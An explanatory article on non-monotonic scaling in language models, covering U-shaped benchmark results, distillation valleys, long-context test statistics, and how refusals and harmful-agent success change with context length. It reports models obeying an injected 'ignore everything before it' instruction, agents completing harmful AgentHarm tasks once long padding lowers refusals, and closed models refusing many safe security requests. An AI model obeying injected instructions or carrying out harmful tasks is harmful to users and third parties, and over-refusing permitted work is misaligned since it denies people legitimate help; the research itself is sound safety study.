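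Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the winning tasks on PaLM, a family of models from Google. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on four of the 11 tasks and improved throughout on one. On the other six, it fell and then rose:

| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
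|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge whether a bet was wise | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Negation QA | Answer questions containing "not" | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quote a new ending | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence, mistakes included | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
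| Modus Tollens | Judge a logical argument | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |

The largest model beat the smallest on only the first two tasks. For Sig Figs, Negation QA and Memo Trap, the only evidence of a recovery is the 540B model's score. The high starting score on Modus Tollens is misleading because the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that always answered yes would score 100% without using any logic. The 1B model had trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the first change in each row reflects a difference in training data as well as size.

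These results are now out of date. GPT-4 scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect in 2023. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found that longer reasoning mostly improved accuracy or left it unchanged. The prize tasks are still clear examples of how a trend can reverse.

### Hindsight Neglect in full

Each Hindsight Neglect prompt starts with ten worked examples about bets. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses, and the given answer is that his decision was wrong. In all ten examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could get the right answers by working out the odds or by looking at the result.

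The two methods give different answers to the final question. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The bet loses 0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5 = $46.70 on average, so the right answer is that he shouldn't have played, but a model that uses the result will give the opposite answer.

Random guessing would score 50%. The 1B model scored close to that, while the 8B model scored 20.0%. With 315 questions, the standard error is two to three points, so chance can't explain either this fall or the rise to 88.3%. If the correct answers are a fair mix of yes and no, the 8B model must have followed the result on at least 60% of the questions. Guessing on the remaining 40% would be enough to produce the observed 20%, since half of those guesses would be right.

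A tester with only the 1B and 62B models would have seen 46.7% and 44.8% and concluded that size made no difference.

### The distractor account

Both groups of researchers suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier, misleading task, which they call a distractor. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Mid-sized models can do only the distractor, so they give the wrong answer. Large models can do the real task.

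Negation QA is a simple example. One question is what a beagle is not a type of, with the options "dog" and "pigeon". A small model may be unable to handle the multiple-choice format. A mid-sized model can connect beagles with dogs but fails to process the "not", so it picks "dog". A larger model processes the "not" and picks "pigeon".

In the mixture model, guessing is the better method for a mid-sized model because it can't yet do the real task. The 8B model's switching loss on Hindsight Neglect was therefore at least 30 points, the difference between the score expected from random guessing and its actual score. The change of method here occurs between models of different sizes, so no single system switched late.

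Scores well below chance are good evidence that a model is making a systematic error, and on Hindsight Neglect the distractor is the likely cause. However, Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative, and they did not test how PaLM reached its answers. Their explanation also fits some tasks better than others. McKenzie and colleagues attribute Memo Trap to a preference for memorized text, which may get stronger as models grow, and they found it harder to predict whether performance on such tasks would recover. GPT-4 still scored below chance on Memo Trap.

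### What a single demonstration changed

If the models were doing the wrong task, an example of the right one should help. Wei and colleagues therefore added one solved example to each prompt. On the four tasks that had kept getting worse, the results became U-shaped or roughly flat:

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | Original | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
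| | One demonstration | 2.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 24.4% |
| Into the Unknown | Original | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| | One demonstration | 49.3% | 50.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% |
| Redefine | Original | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| | One demonstration | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Injection (loss, lower is better) | Original | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| | One demonstration | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

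The largest model improved on all four tasks, but where the curve is U-shaped, performance still falls before it rises. On Into the Unknown, where the model must choose which of two facts would help answer a question, the demonstration raised the 540B model's score by 11 points and lowered the 62B model's by 12. The effect of a single example can thus depend on model size, whereas in early ascent the effect depends on the number of examples, with a few lowering a model's performance and more raising it.

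The choice of demonstration also mattered. For the results above, each question came with a different, randomly chosen demonstration. When Wei and colleagues used the same handwritten demonstration for every question, all models scored below 3% on Pattern Match Suppression, which asks models to end a repeating pattern unexpectedly.

Adding written reasoning to the demonstration had a larger effect. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect then rose with each increase in model size, from 54.9% to 56.5%, 90.8% and 97.1%. The valley therefore depended on both the models and the prompt, and a forecast based on direct answers would not have applied to the same models when they wrote out their reasoning.

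### Prompt injection: better, then worse

Prompt Injection produced the opposite pattern. The model must repeat or capitalize some sentences without following any instructions in them. The last sentence is an instruction, such as a request to ignore everything before it and list the Seven Dwarves.

In several model families, performance improved up to a training compute of about 10²¹ calculations and then got worse, a pattern McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. They suggest that the smallest models couldn't do the copying task, somewhat larger ones could, and the largest began to obey the inserted instruction. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to be more resistant to this kind of attack.

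The measure was loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the correct text, so part of the decline could come from models growing more confident in the wrong continuation. PaLM's loss on the original prompts improved from 2.2 to 1.7 at the largest size, although Wei and colleagues still classify the task as inverse scaling. With four model sizes, it is hard to tell whether this improvement is the start of a recovery.

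### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) ran 56 models on six multiple-choice tests and grouped each test's questions by difficulty. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again.

The two trends can cancel out in the average, as in this hypothetical example:

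| Questions | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 55% | 50% | 80% |
| Hard | 25% | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Average | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 60% |

The average is flat for three models and then jumps. Researchers call such a jump an emergent ability, and Wu and Lo propose that cancellation is one cause. Here the average would also hide a 15-point valley on the hard questions.

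One of their hard questions fits the distractor account. It asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't" flow. On average, smaller models gave a probability of 29% to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't" and 18% to the correct one.

The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may exaggerate the dip. They rated each question's difficulty by how well the models below the jump did on it, using the score −(1 − p)², where *p* is the probability of the correct answer. A model that guesses evenly among four options scores −0.56 on every question, so it has no influence on the ranking. If the smallest models mostly guess, the ranking depends on the mid-sized ones, and the questions those models happen to get wrong end up in the hard group. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would avoid this problem.

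Wu and Lo also used the pattern to make forecasts. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the jump, extended both curves, and averaged them. On MMLU, this predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. However, they located the jump by eye from the full results and chose curve shapes to match the patterns they had observed, neither of which a forecaster with only the smaller models could do.

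### Evidence from newer model families

Some recent models still score lower than smaller models in the same family, even on ordinary benchmarks. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open vision-language models from four families. They compared each model with every larger one in its family on subtasks with at least 20 questions. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model got at least five more questions right.

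Some of these drops are too large to be noise. On a set of 150 visual jigsaw puzzles, the 4B version of Qwen3-VL scored 84% and the 32B version 62%. The smaller model solved 44 puzzles that the larger one failed, and the reverse happened on 11.

The total of 375 drops is weaker evidence. Only 133 were significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of tests. If the models in every comparison had been equally good, chance could have produced up to about 520 significant drops. Larger models are usually better, which makes chance reversals rarer, but many of the smaller drops could still be noise. Saxena and colleagues treat these significance tests as exploratory.

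They also report that 87% of the affected curves went both up and down, which includes peaks and small fluctuations as well as valleys. Models in a family can also differ in their training data, vision component and design. For example, Qwen3-VL's 30B-A3B model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so by that measure it is smaller than the 4B model that beat it by 24 points on the jigsaws. Excluding models of this type left 193 drops.

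*Drive-P2D* (2026), a benchmark of driving decisions, provides a clearer example of a dip at a middle size. In the InternVL family, the 38B model scored well below the general trend, with or without an example in the prompt. It wrote more step-by-step analysis than the smaller models, but its reasoning was less complete than the larger model's. On one task, it sorted the options into categories and then assumed it had to choose one from each, even if a category had no correct option. This is some evidence of a change of method, but it comes from a single mid-sized model, which may have been unusual in other ways.

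Prompts can also cause such reversals. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found inverse scaling on 7.7% of standard benchmark problems and attributed it to prompts that led larger models to overthink. Changing the prompt showed that the larger models could do better.

### A little training data can do harm

A similar dip can occur as developers add training data. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) applied distillation to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two non-reasoning models. The training examples were competitive programming solutions, with full written reasoning, from DeepSeek-R1 and KAT-V1-40B.

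They trained separate copies of each model on 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples and tested them on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The results for Qwen were as follows:

| Training examples | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12.6% | under 6.3% | about 19% | 26.4% |
| Answers finished within 32,000 tokens | not reported | 18% | 35% | 58% |
| Answers opening with the reasoning marker | not reported | 14% | 35% | 57% |

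Llama's score also fell by more than half with 1,000 examples, rose to about 50% above its starting point with 10,000, and doubled from there with 30,000. The same pattern in two models is fairly good evidence that the valley on this benchmark is real.

Much of the failure came from answers that never ended, often because the model repeated itself. Assuming unfinished answers scored zero, Qwen got at most about a third of its finished answers right with 1,000 examples and 45% with 30,000. That gap is much smaller than the gap in overall scores. But unfinished answers can't be the whole explanation, because Llama scored much higher with 10,000 examples than with 1,000 even though it finished fewer answers (35% versus 46%).

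The valley may also be narrower than the table suggests. In other runs, He and colleagues trained Qwen on 4,000 examples from a different set of problems. It scored 17.9% after training on easier problems and 13.7% after training on harder ones, both above its original 12.6%. With that data, the valley must have ended by 4,000 examples.

The runs with more data also got more training. Each run went through its examples five times and adjusted the model after every 128 examples, so the smallest run made only about 39 adjustments, compared with about 1,170 for the largest. Training for longer on the smallest run's 1,000 examples would show whether the model needed more data or just more training.

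### Small models that never fully recovered

*Through the Valley* (2025) largely avoids this complication. Luo, Li and colleagues trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Their settings imply 3,000 to 4,000 adjustments per training run, regardless of the amount of data. The dip still appeared, so too few adjustments can't be the only cause. However, they used smaller batches of examples for the smaller datasets, which may have made that training less stable.

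Larger models recovered sooner. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45% with 8,000 training examples, exceeded its original score with 16,000, and reached 66% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 examples to slightly exceed its original score. Gemma 3 1B fell from 24% to about 6% with 8,000 examples and recovered only to 15% with 220,000. Qwen2.5-0.5B started at 14% and ended at 11%.

There is good evidence that the models changed how they worked. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of answers in which the Qwen models reconsidered or rechecked their work rose from under 5% to about 75%. Luo and colleagues counted an answer only if both a keyword search and a language model detected this behaviour.

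They propose that the models copied the style of long reasoning before they could do it reliably, and that mistakes built up over the longer answers. To test this, they gave the models 400 arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy dropped by 30%.

The simple error model used earlier for long searches predicts a drop of roughly this size. A model that is right 90% of the time would be right about 53% of the time if it took six times as many equally risky steps. But the experiment did not vary length separately from training. The training may also have made each step less reliable, or confusion may have caused both the mistakes and the long answers.

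One published answer suggests that the errors were not independent. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B added 59 to 11,250 and got 11,299 instead of 11,309. It then checked its work several times and repeated the same error. The version trained on 64,000 examples also checked its work repeatedly but reached the right answer.

Switching to the new method early can create a valley here, unlike in the earlier mixture-model example, because the new method improves with training data. The models adopted long reasoning while they were still bad at it, then got better at it.

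### Forecasts from a few sizes or checkpoints

These curves make small pilot studies risky. A developer who tried 1,000 coding examples might conclude that distillation doesn't work, although 10,000 would have improved the model's score by half. The score right after distillation can also be a poor guide to how well the model will do after further training. Luo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B still scored below its original level after 128,000 examples, but that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then raised its score to 13% above that level.

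Performance can also reverse direction between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. McKenzie and colleagues followed Anthropic models through 15 checkpoints. On the Resisting Correction task, most models got worse and then better, but the largest model's performance rose and fell again near the end of training. On Modus Tollens, performance flipped several times at every model size. A straight line through two or three checkpoints would have missed these changes.

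A trend across model sizes may also depend on which size the developers used to choose their settings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a method for making models less prone to misaligned behaviour. The method was ineffective in a 30B model, effective at 120B and mixed at 550B. The researchers had tuned it on the 120B model, so the peak at that size may be due more to the tuning than to size.

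Forecasts are more accurate when they use many models and predict the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted such limits to thousands of models. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models held for later ones with an error below 2%, while the limit for maths kept rising. However, the fitted curves can only rise or level off, and they describe top scores on whole benchmarks, so they could be accurate even if a particular model had a deep dip on one type of question.

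A dip across models also requires a different test from a dip across inputs. If the 8B model in a family fails at a task, a developer can find the problem by running that model on typical examples, and can then deploy another size instead. Testing only the 1B and 62B models won't reveal the problem, however many questions the test includes. If a model fails only on inputs of medium length, the developer has to test that model on inputs of that length.

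## Dips in long-document tests: real valleys or noise?

Tests on long documents run one model at many input lengths, so they are an obvious place to look for a valley. Some published scores fall at a middle length and then recover, but these scores often come from only a few dozen questions, so a handful of unlucky answers can produce the same pattern.

### Fiction.liveBench and its published dips

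Fiction.liveBench tests how well models understand stories from Fiction.live, a site where writers share and discuss their work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says it has 36 questions about 30 stories. To answer them, a model has to follow the order of events, keep track of what each character knows, and infer what the story only implies. In *Do long context windows actually work?*, danjcleary quotes an example in which the model reads a story and then has to say which names a character called Jerome would list.

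Each story comes in several versions, from almost the shortest possible text up to the original. The shorter versions are meant to keep the key details. Models answer the questions separately at each length. There are 36 questions, so each is worth 2.8 percentage points.

Scores for two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, dipped and then recovered. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a table in which o3 was perfect up to 8,000 tokens, fluctuated at 16,000 and 60,000, and collapsed at 192,000. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dipped slightly at 8,000 tokens, then recovered and stayed above 90% up to 192,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* gives o3's score at 128,000 tokens as 100%. If both reports describe the same run, o3 dipped at least once and returned to a perfect score before it collapsed.

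Most models on the benchmark get worse as the input gets longer. For each model, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length, using Fiction.liveBench scores for 37 models and MRCR scores for 49. The lines explained 79% of the variation on average. The rest could be noise, a curved decline or real dips, and a straight-line fit can't show which.

### Testing a fall from 33 to 24 correct answers

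Suppose a model answers 33 of the 36 questions correctly at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 16,000 and 33 again at 32,000. Its accuracy falls from 92% to 67% and recovers. The simplest test divides the fall by its standard error, treating the two scores as if they came from 72 unrelated questions:

z = (0.917 − 0.667) / √(0.917 × 0.083/36 + 0.667 × 0.333/36) ≈ 0.25/0.091 ≈ 2.7.

If length had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 0.6% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. The 0.6% comes from a normal approximation, which is poor for such small counts. Fisher's exact test doesn't need the approximation and gives 1.8%.

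Neither calculation accounts for the same questions being used at each length. A paired test does, by comparing each question's results at the two lengths. It counts only the questions whose results differ, because the others provide no evidence of a change. If length had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely.

The published scores don't include results for individual questions, but the totals leave only four possibilities. The model got three questions wrong at 8,000 tokens, so it could have gotten zero, one, two or three of those right at 16,000. The last column adjusts for checking eight lengths and reporting the deepest dip.

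| Right only at 8,000 | Right only at 16,000 | Same result at both | Paired p-value | Adjusted for eight lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 27 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 10 | 1 | 25 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 11 | 2 | 23 | 2.2% | 18% |
| 12 | 3 | 21 | 3.5% | 28% |

The fall is significant in every row before the adjustment, but in only one row after it. Anyone with the question-level results could find out which row applies.

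o3's dip is easier to assess because its scores on either side were perfect, so it could only lose questions. It would have had to lose six for a significant fall, and nine after adjusting for a choice among eight lengths. A drop to 31 out of 36, or 86%, would not be significant even before the adjustment.

The recovery adds less evidence than it seems to. In the example, the rise from 24 to 33 would have a p-value in the same range as the fall, but a single unlucky run at 16,000 tokens would produce both changes. Repeating the test at 16,000 tokens, rather than at 32,000, could rule this out.

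### Correcting for the choice of the worst cell

People usually notice a dip by looking through a whole table for odd scores. Suppose a table covers 37 models at ten lengths. Eight of those lengths have a neighbour on each side, so a valley could appear in 37 × 8 = 296 cells. If each cell had a 1% chance of showing a convincing dip by luck, we would expect about three false valleys.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of cells that could have attracted attention, here 296. Even in the most favourable row above, this raises the p-value from 0.4% to over 100%, so the fall from 33 to 24 would be no evidence of a real dip. To pass the corrected test, the model would have to lose at least 14 questions without gaining any, a fall from 33 to 19 or lower.

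This correction is cautious and can miss real dips. A tester with the question-level results could simulate the whole table. For each model, they would fit the best curve that never rises with length, then use these curves to generate thousands of artificial tables in which some questions are consistently harder than others. If the deepest dip in an artificial table is rarely as deep as the deepest in the real one, luck is a poor explanation for the real dip.

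Choosing the worst cell also exaggerates the depth of the dip. If a model were right 80% of the time at every length and its scores varied independently, the lowest of ten scores, each based on 36 questions, would average about 70%. The lowest of 296 such scores would be about 60%. On a second run, either score would probably be closer to 80%.

Replication needs to start from a prediction. A tester who has seen a dip at 16,000 tokens can predict that it will recur there, fix the model version and settings, and run 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens again. Because the tester is now checking only one predicted dip, the p-value needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Running the same questions many times would show whether the model reliably does worse on these texts. Testing new stories would show whether the dip also occurs on other texts, and testing at 12,000 and 24,000 tokens would show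 roughly how wide it is. The number of questions needed depends on how deep a dip the tester wants to detect.

A model's code can also suggest where to expect a dip. Phi-3's code had a threshold at 4,096 tokens, which was reason to suspect that length without searching a table of results. A dip there would be much stronger evidence of a real valley than an equally deep dip at a length with no known significance.

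### What can imitate a valley

A dip can be statistically significant and still have nothing to do with how the model handles length. A common cause is that the questions differ between lengths. *LongBench v2* groups its results by text length: up to 32,000 words, 32,000 to 128,000, and 128,000 to 2 million. If the middle group has harder questions, accuracy will dip there for any model.

Even Fiction.liveBench may not use all its questions at every length. The Decoder lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at 128,000 tokens as 90.6%, which is impossible with 36 equally weighted questions, since 32 correct answers would make 88.9% and 33 would make 91.7%. With 36 or fewer questions, only 29 correct out of 32 rounds to 90.6%, so four questions appear to be missing. If those four were hard, leaving them out would make a recovery look larger than it was.

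Shortening a story can also remove a clue. If the 16,000-token version lacks a detail that the 8,000-token and 32,000-token versions include, accuracy will dip at 16,000. A tester can check for this by comparing models, because a missing clue should lower most models' scores at the same length. But models may also share a real weakness at that length, so reading the story is a better check.

Texts that exceed a model's context window can also distort scores. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept only the most recent part of any input that was too long. This can remove information the model needs and so exaggerate a decline. Leaving out such inputs could instead produce a false recovery, because the remaining questions may be easier. *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, included some questions that exceeded models' windows. It also found that some models stopped following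 formatting instructions on long inputs, which can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

The way a provider runs a model also affects its scores. Epoch AI measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of graduate-level science questions, against a published 65%, and attributed such gaps to differences in evaluation settings. A ten-point gap between two tests is harmless if each covers every length, but a table that takes its middle lengths from one test and the rest from the other could show a valley that neither test found. A provider that sends long requests to separate servers, as Anthropic did in August 2025, could create a similar problem within one test.

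When a language model marks the answers, changing the judge can have the same effect. The safest approach is to save every answer and re-mark the answers for all document lengths with the same judge and instructions. Checking some answers by hand would show whether the judge is stricter with longer or more hesitant replies, which a model may give at some document lengths.

Some charts have the opposite problem and hide valleys. *SagaScale* plots cumulative accuracy, the average over all books up to a given length. Suppose a model scores 80% on short books, 50% on medium ones and 80% on long ones, with equal numbers of each. Its cumulative accuracy would be 80%, 65% and 70%, so the 30-point recovery on long books would look like a 5-point rise.

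### Controlled studies mostly find a steady decline

Several studies avoid some of these problems by keeping the task the same and changing only the amount of text around it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used short problems in maths, general knowledge and programming. Each prompt began with the information needed for the problem and ended with the question, with up to about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text in between.

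In tests by Du and colleagues, accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even though the models could still find the information. Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. In the strictest version, the researchers blocked the model's attention to everything except the information and the question. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points at 30,000 tokens, so distraction can't be the full explanation.

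The decline was not perfectly smooth. Gemini 2.0 scored 86.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with no added text. It scored 75.0% with 7,500 blank tokens, 83.5% with 15,000 and 84.2% with 30,000. This apparent valley may be noise. In an unpaired test, the p-value is about 1% for the fall and about 6% for the first step of the recovery. Neither would be significant after correcting for having picked this dip from a table of 12 model-task combinations, each with two middle lengths. The table also gives identical figures for Claude on two unrelated tasks, which suggests a copying error and is another reason to repeat the test before drawing conclusions. On grade-school maths, Gemini did better with blank space than without it at every length tested.

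Newer models' performance also declines steadily as tasks get longer. Zeng and colleagues gave models tasks such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages, then added more material while keeping the instructions the same. They used 15 tasks with five variations each, for 75 attempts per length. The table shows three of the seven models.

| Tokens of material | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
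|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 80.0% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The seven models were compared across a total of 42 steps from one tested length to the next. Accuracy fell in 40 of them, stayed level in one and rose in one, where DeepSeek succeeded on one more attempt out of 75. This is good evidence against wide, deep valleys on these tasks, but the tests would have missed a dip narrow enough to fit between two tested lengths.

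Most models used their tools more as the material grew to 96,000 tokens, but beyond that their tool use levelled off. Accuracy did not recover, as was also the case for the models in *RELIC* that wrote less reasoning about longer strings.

*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, also found that performance declined consistently as inputs got longer, whether models used a little reasoning or a lot. Extra reasoning often helped very little below 4,000 tokens and helped more on longer inputs. A system that was slow to increase its reasoning as inputs grew could therefore lose accuracy at middle lengths. *CL-bench* did not test this because it kept the reasoning setting fixed.

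### Random lengths in the 2026 copying study

Tests at fixed lengths can miss the same narrow band every time. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, reduced this risk by choosing lengths at random. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models to copy strings made of two repeating symbols. The strings ran from 128 to about 4,095 tokens, with 50 of each type in each of five octaves. All the models became less accurate as the strings got longer.

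Random lengths can fall anywhere in the octave, but averaging their results can still hide a narrow valley. Suppose a model failed on every string 3,000 to 3,099 tokens long. That band covers about 5% of the top octave, so it would contain two or three of the 50 strings and lower the average by at most about 5 points. To find it, a tester would have to plot each result at its exact length.

Wen and colleagues suspect that models mix two methods of copying. A model can work out the position of the next symbol and look it up, or it can find an earlier passage that matches what it has just written and copy what came next. The matching method fails when a string contains many similar passages, and repetition did make the models less accurate. In a small transformer trained to copy, the attention patterns showed signs of both methods. Wen and colleagues did not examine the internals of the larger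 models, so the evidence for those models is indirect.

According to Wen and colleagues, the position method works poorly beyond the lengths used in training, and the matching method is unreliable wherever text repeats. A mixture of the two could therefore lose accuracy steadily, as the models did.

Du and colleagues tested two methods that together could produce a valley. Mistral 7B either answered maths problems directly or first recited the relevant information and then solved the problem from that shorter text. The last row combines the two methods' scores for a hypothetical system that starts reciting only above 10,000 tokens.

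| Added tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Recite first | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Recite only above 10,000 | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

The combined system has a deep valley, with a switching loss of 23.3 points at 7,500 tokens, although neither method has one on its own. A product that summarizes or searches long documents but passes shorter ones straight to the model could therefore have a valley even if tests of the model alone show a steady decline.

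### "Lost in the middle" is about position

The "lost in the middle" effect concerns where a fact appears within a text, although people sometimes cite it as an example of a dip at medium lengths. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models were less accurate when the relevant fact was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. Testing for this effect means moving the fact while keeping the length fixed, whereas testing for a valley by length means changing the length while keeping the fact's relative position fixed or randomizing it.

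A test can show a false valley if the fact's relative position changes along with the input's length. Suppose a tester always puts a fact 4,000 tokens from the start and adds text after it. The fact is at the end of a 4,000-token input, in the middle of an 8,000-token input, and about 6% of the way through a 64,000-token input. As the input grew, a model that neglects the middle would do well, then badly, then well again, even though length had no effect.

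The effect has become much weaker on simple questions. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a Google study, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash accurately answered simple factual questions wherever the fact appeared, even in inputs close to the model's maximum length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models with a fact at 11 positions and found no notable variation by position. Chroma sells retrieval software and has an interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable, but this result doesn't serve that interest.

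Neither finding shows whether position still matters when a model has to combine several facts. Length can also reduce accuracy without any position effect. The models Chroma tested got worse as inputs grew, and those Du and colleagues tested got worse even when the relevant information came immediately before the question.

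## Refusals and harmful actions as the context grows

Long inputs usually make models less accurate, and a model that loses track of a harmful task does less damage. But long inputs can also change how often a model refuses, so the most dangerous length may be an intermediate one.

### Why safety needs two curves

A model completes a harmful task only if it agrees to try and then succeeds. Roughly,

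harm = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate,

where the success rate is the share of attempted tasks that the model completes. In this hypothetical example, both rates fall steadily as the context grows:

| Context length (tokens) | Refusal rate | Success rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| 32,000 | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 128,000 | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| 512,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

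A tester who tried only the shortest and longest inputs would measure 5% harm both times and miss the 35% in between. This rise in harm is a valley in safety, but it doesn't require the model to change methods. It occurs because the model's refusal rate and its ability to carry out harmful actions fall at different speeds as the context grows.

If *w* is the model's willingness (1 minus the refusal rate) and *c* is its success rate, harm is *H* = *wc* and

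H′/H = w′/w + c′/c.

Harm therefore rises as long as willingness grows by a larger factor than success shrinks. Between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, willingness quadruples while success barely changes, so harm rises. Between 32,000 and 128,000, willingness grows by 60% but success falls by more than half, so harm falls. Models that refuse almost everything on short inputs have the most room for a rise in willingness, since a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% doubles the number of harmful requests they accept. If refusals rise with length while success falls, harm declines.

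Measuring only one factor, such as refusals, can mislead even when context length doesn't vary. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models safe and risky requests about software vulnerabilities, then checked whether the work succeeded. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59–64% of the risky requests. A low refusal rate matters much more in a model that succeeds this often than in one that would fail anyway.

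### How *When Refusals Fail* tested agents

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured both factors at many context lengths. They tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, on a benchmark called AgentHarm. Its public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison. The tools are simulated, so the agents sent no real posts or emails.

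AgentHarm offers each task with more or less guidance. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that failures would come mainly from the length of the context. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, and up to 800,000 for one model. There were four types:

- **Random:** tokens drawn at random, which form no meaningful text.
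- **Non-relevant:** passages of fiction.
- **Relevant:** articles and textbook passages related to the category of the task.
- **Multi-task:** descriptions of other tasks, which the agent had instructions to ignore.

The padding came either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it. The harm score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed. The refusal rate is the share of attempts that a second language model labelled as refusals. The table shows the results with random padding after the task.

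| Model | Context window | Refusal rate on harmful tasks | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | About 5% unpadded, about 40% at 200K, lower again at 800K | By 200K, harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% and the harm score to about a third |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Fell slightly up to 50K, jumped near the context limit | Harm score rose up to 50K, then returned to about its unpadded level |
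| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | About 80% unpadded, much lower at 200K | Fell sharply between 50K and 100K, reaching zero on harmless tasks at 200K |
| GPT-5 | 400K | Very high throughout | Harm score started low and fell slightly |

### How firm the two reversals are

The study's error bars show one standard deviation across all tasks and at least three runs. This spread of individual results is much wider than the uncertainty in an average, so overlapping bars don't rule out a real difference. The number of tasks is a better guide to how reliable a difference is.

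GPT-4.1-nano's increase in refusals from 5% to 40%, or from about 2 to about 18 of 44 tasks, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The later decrease is less certain, because Hadeliya and colleagues don't give its size and it depends on one context length. If each task counts as one observation, the refusal rate at 800,000 tokens would have to be about 20% or lower for the decrease to be statistically significant.

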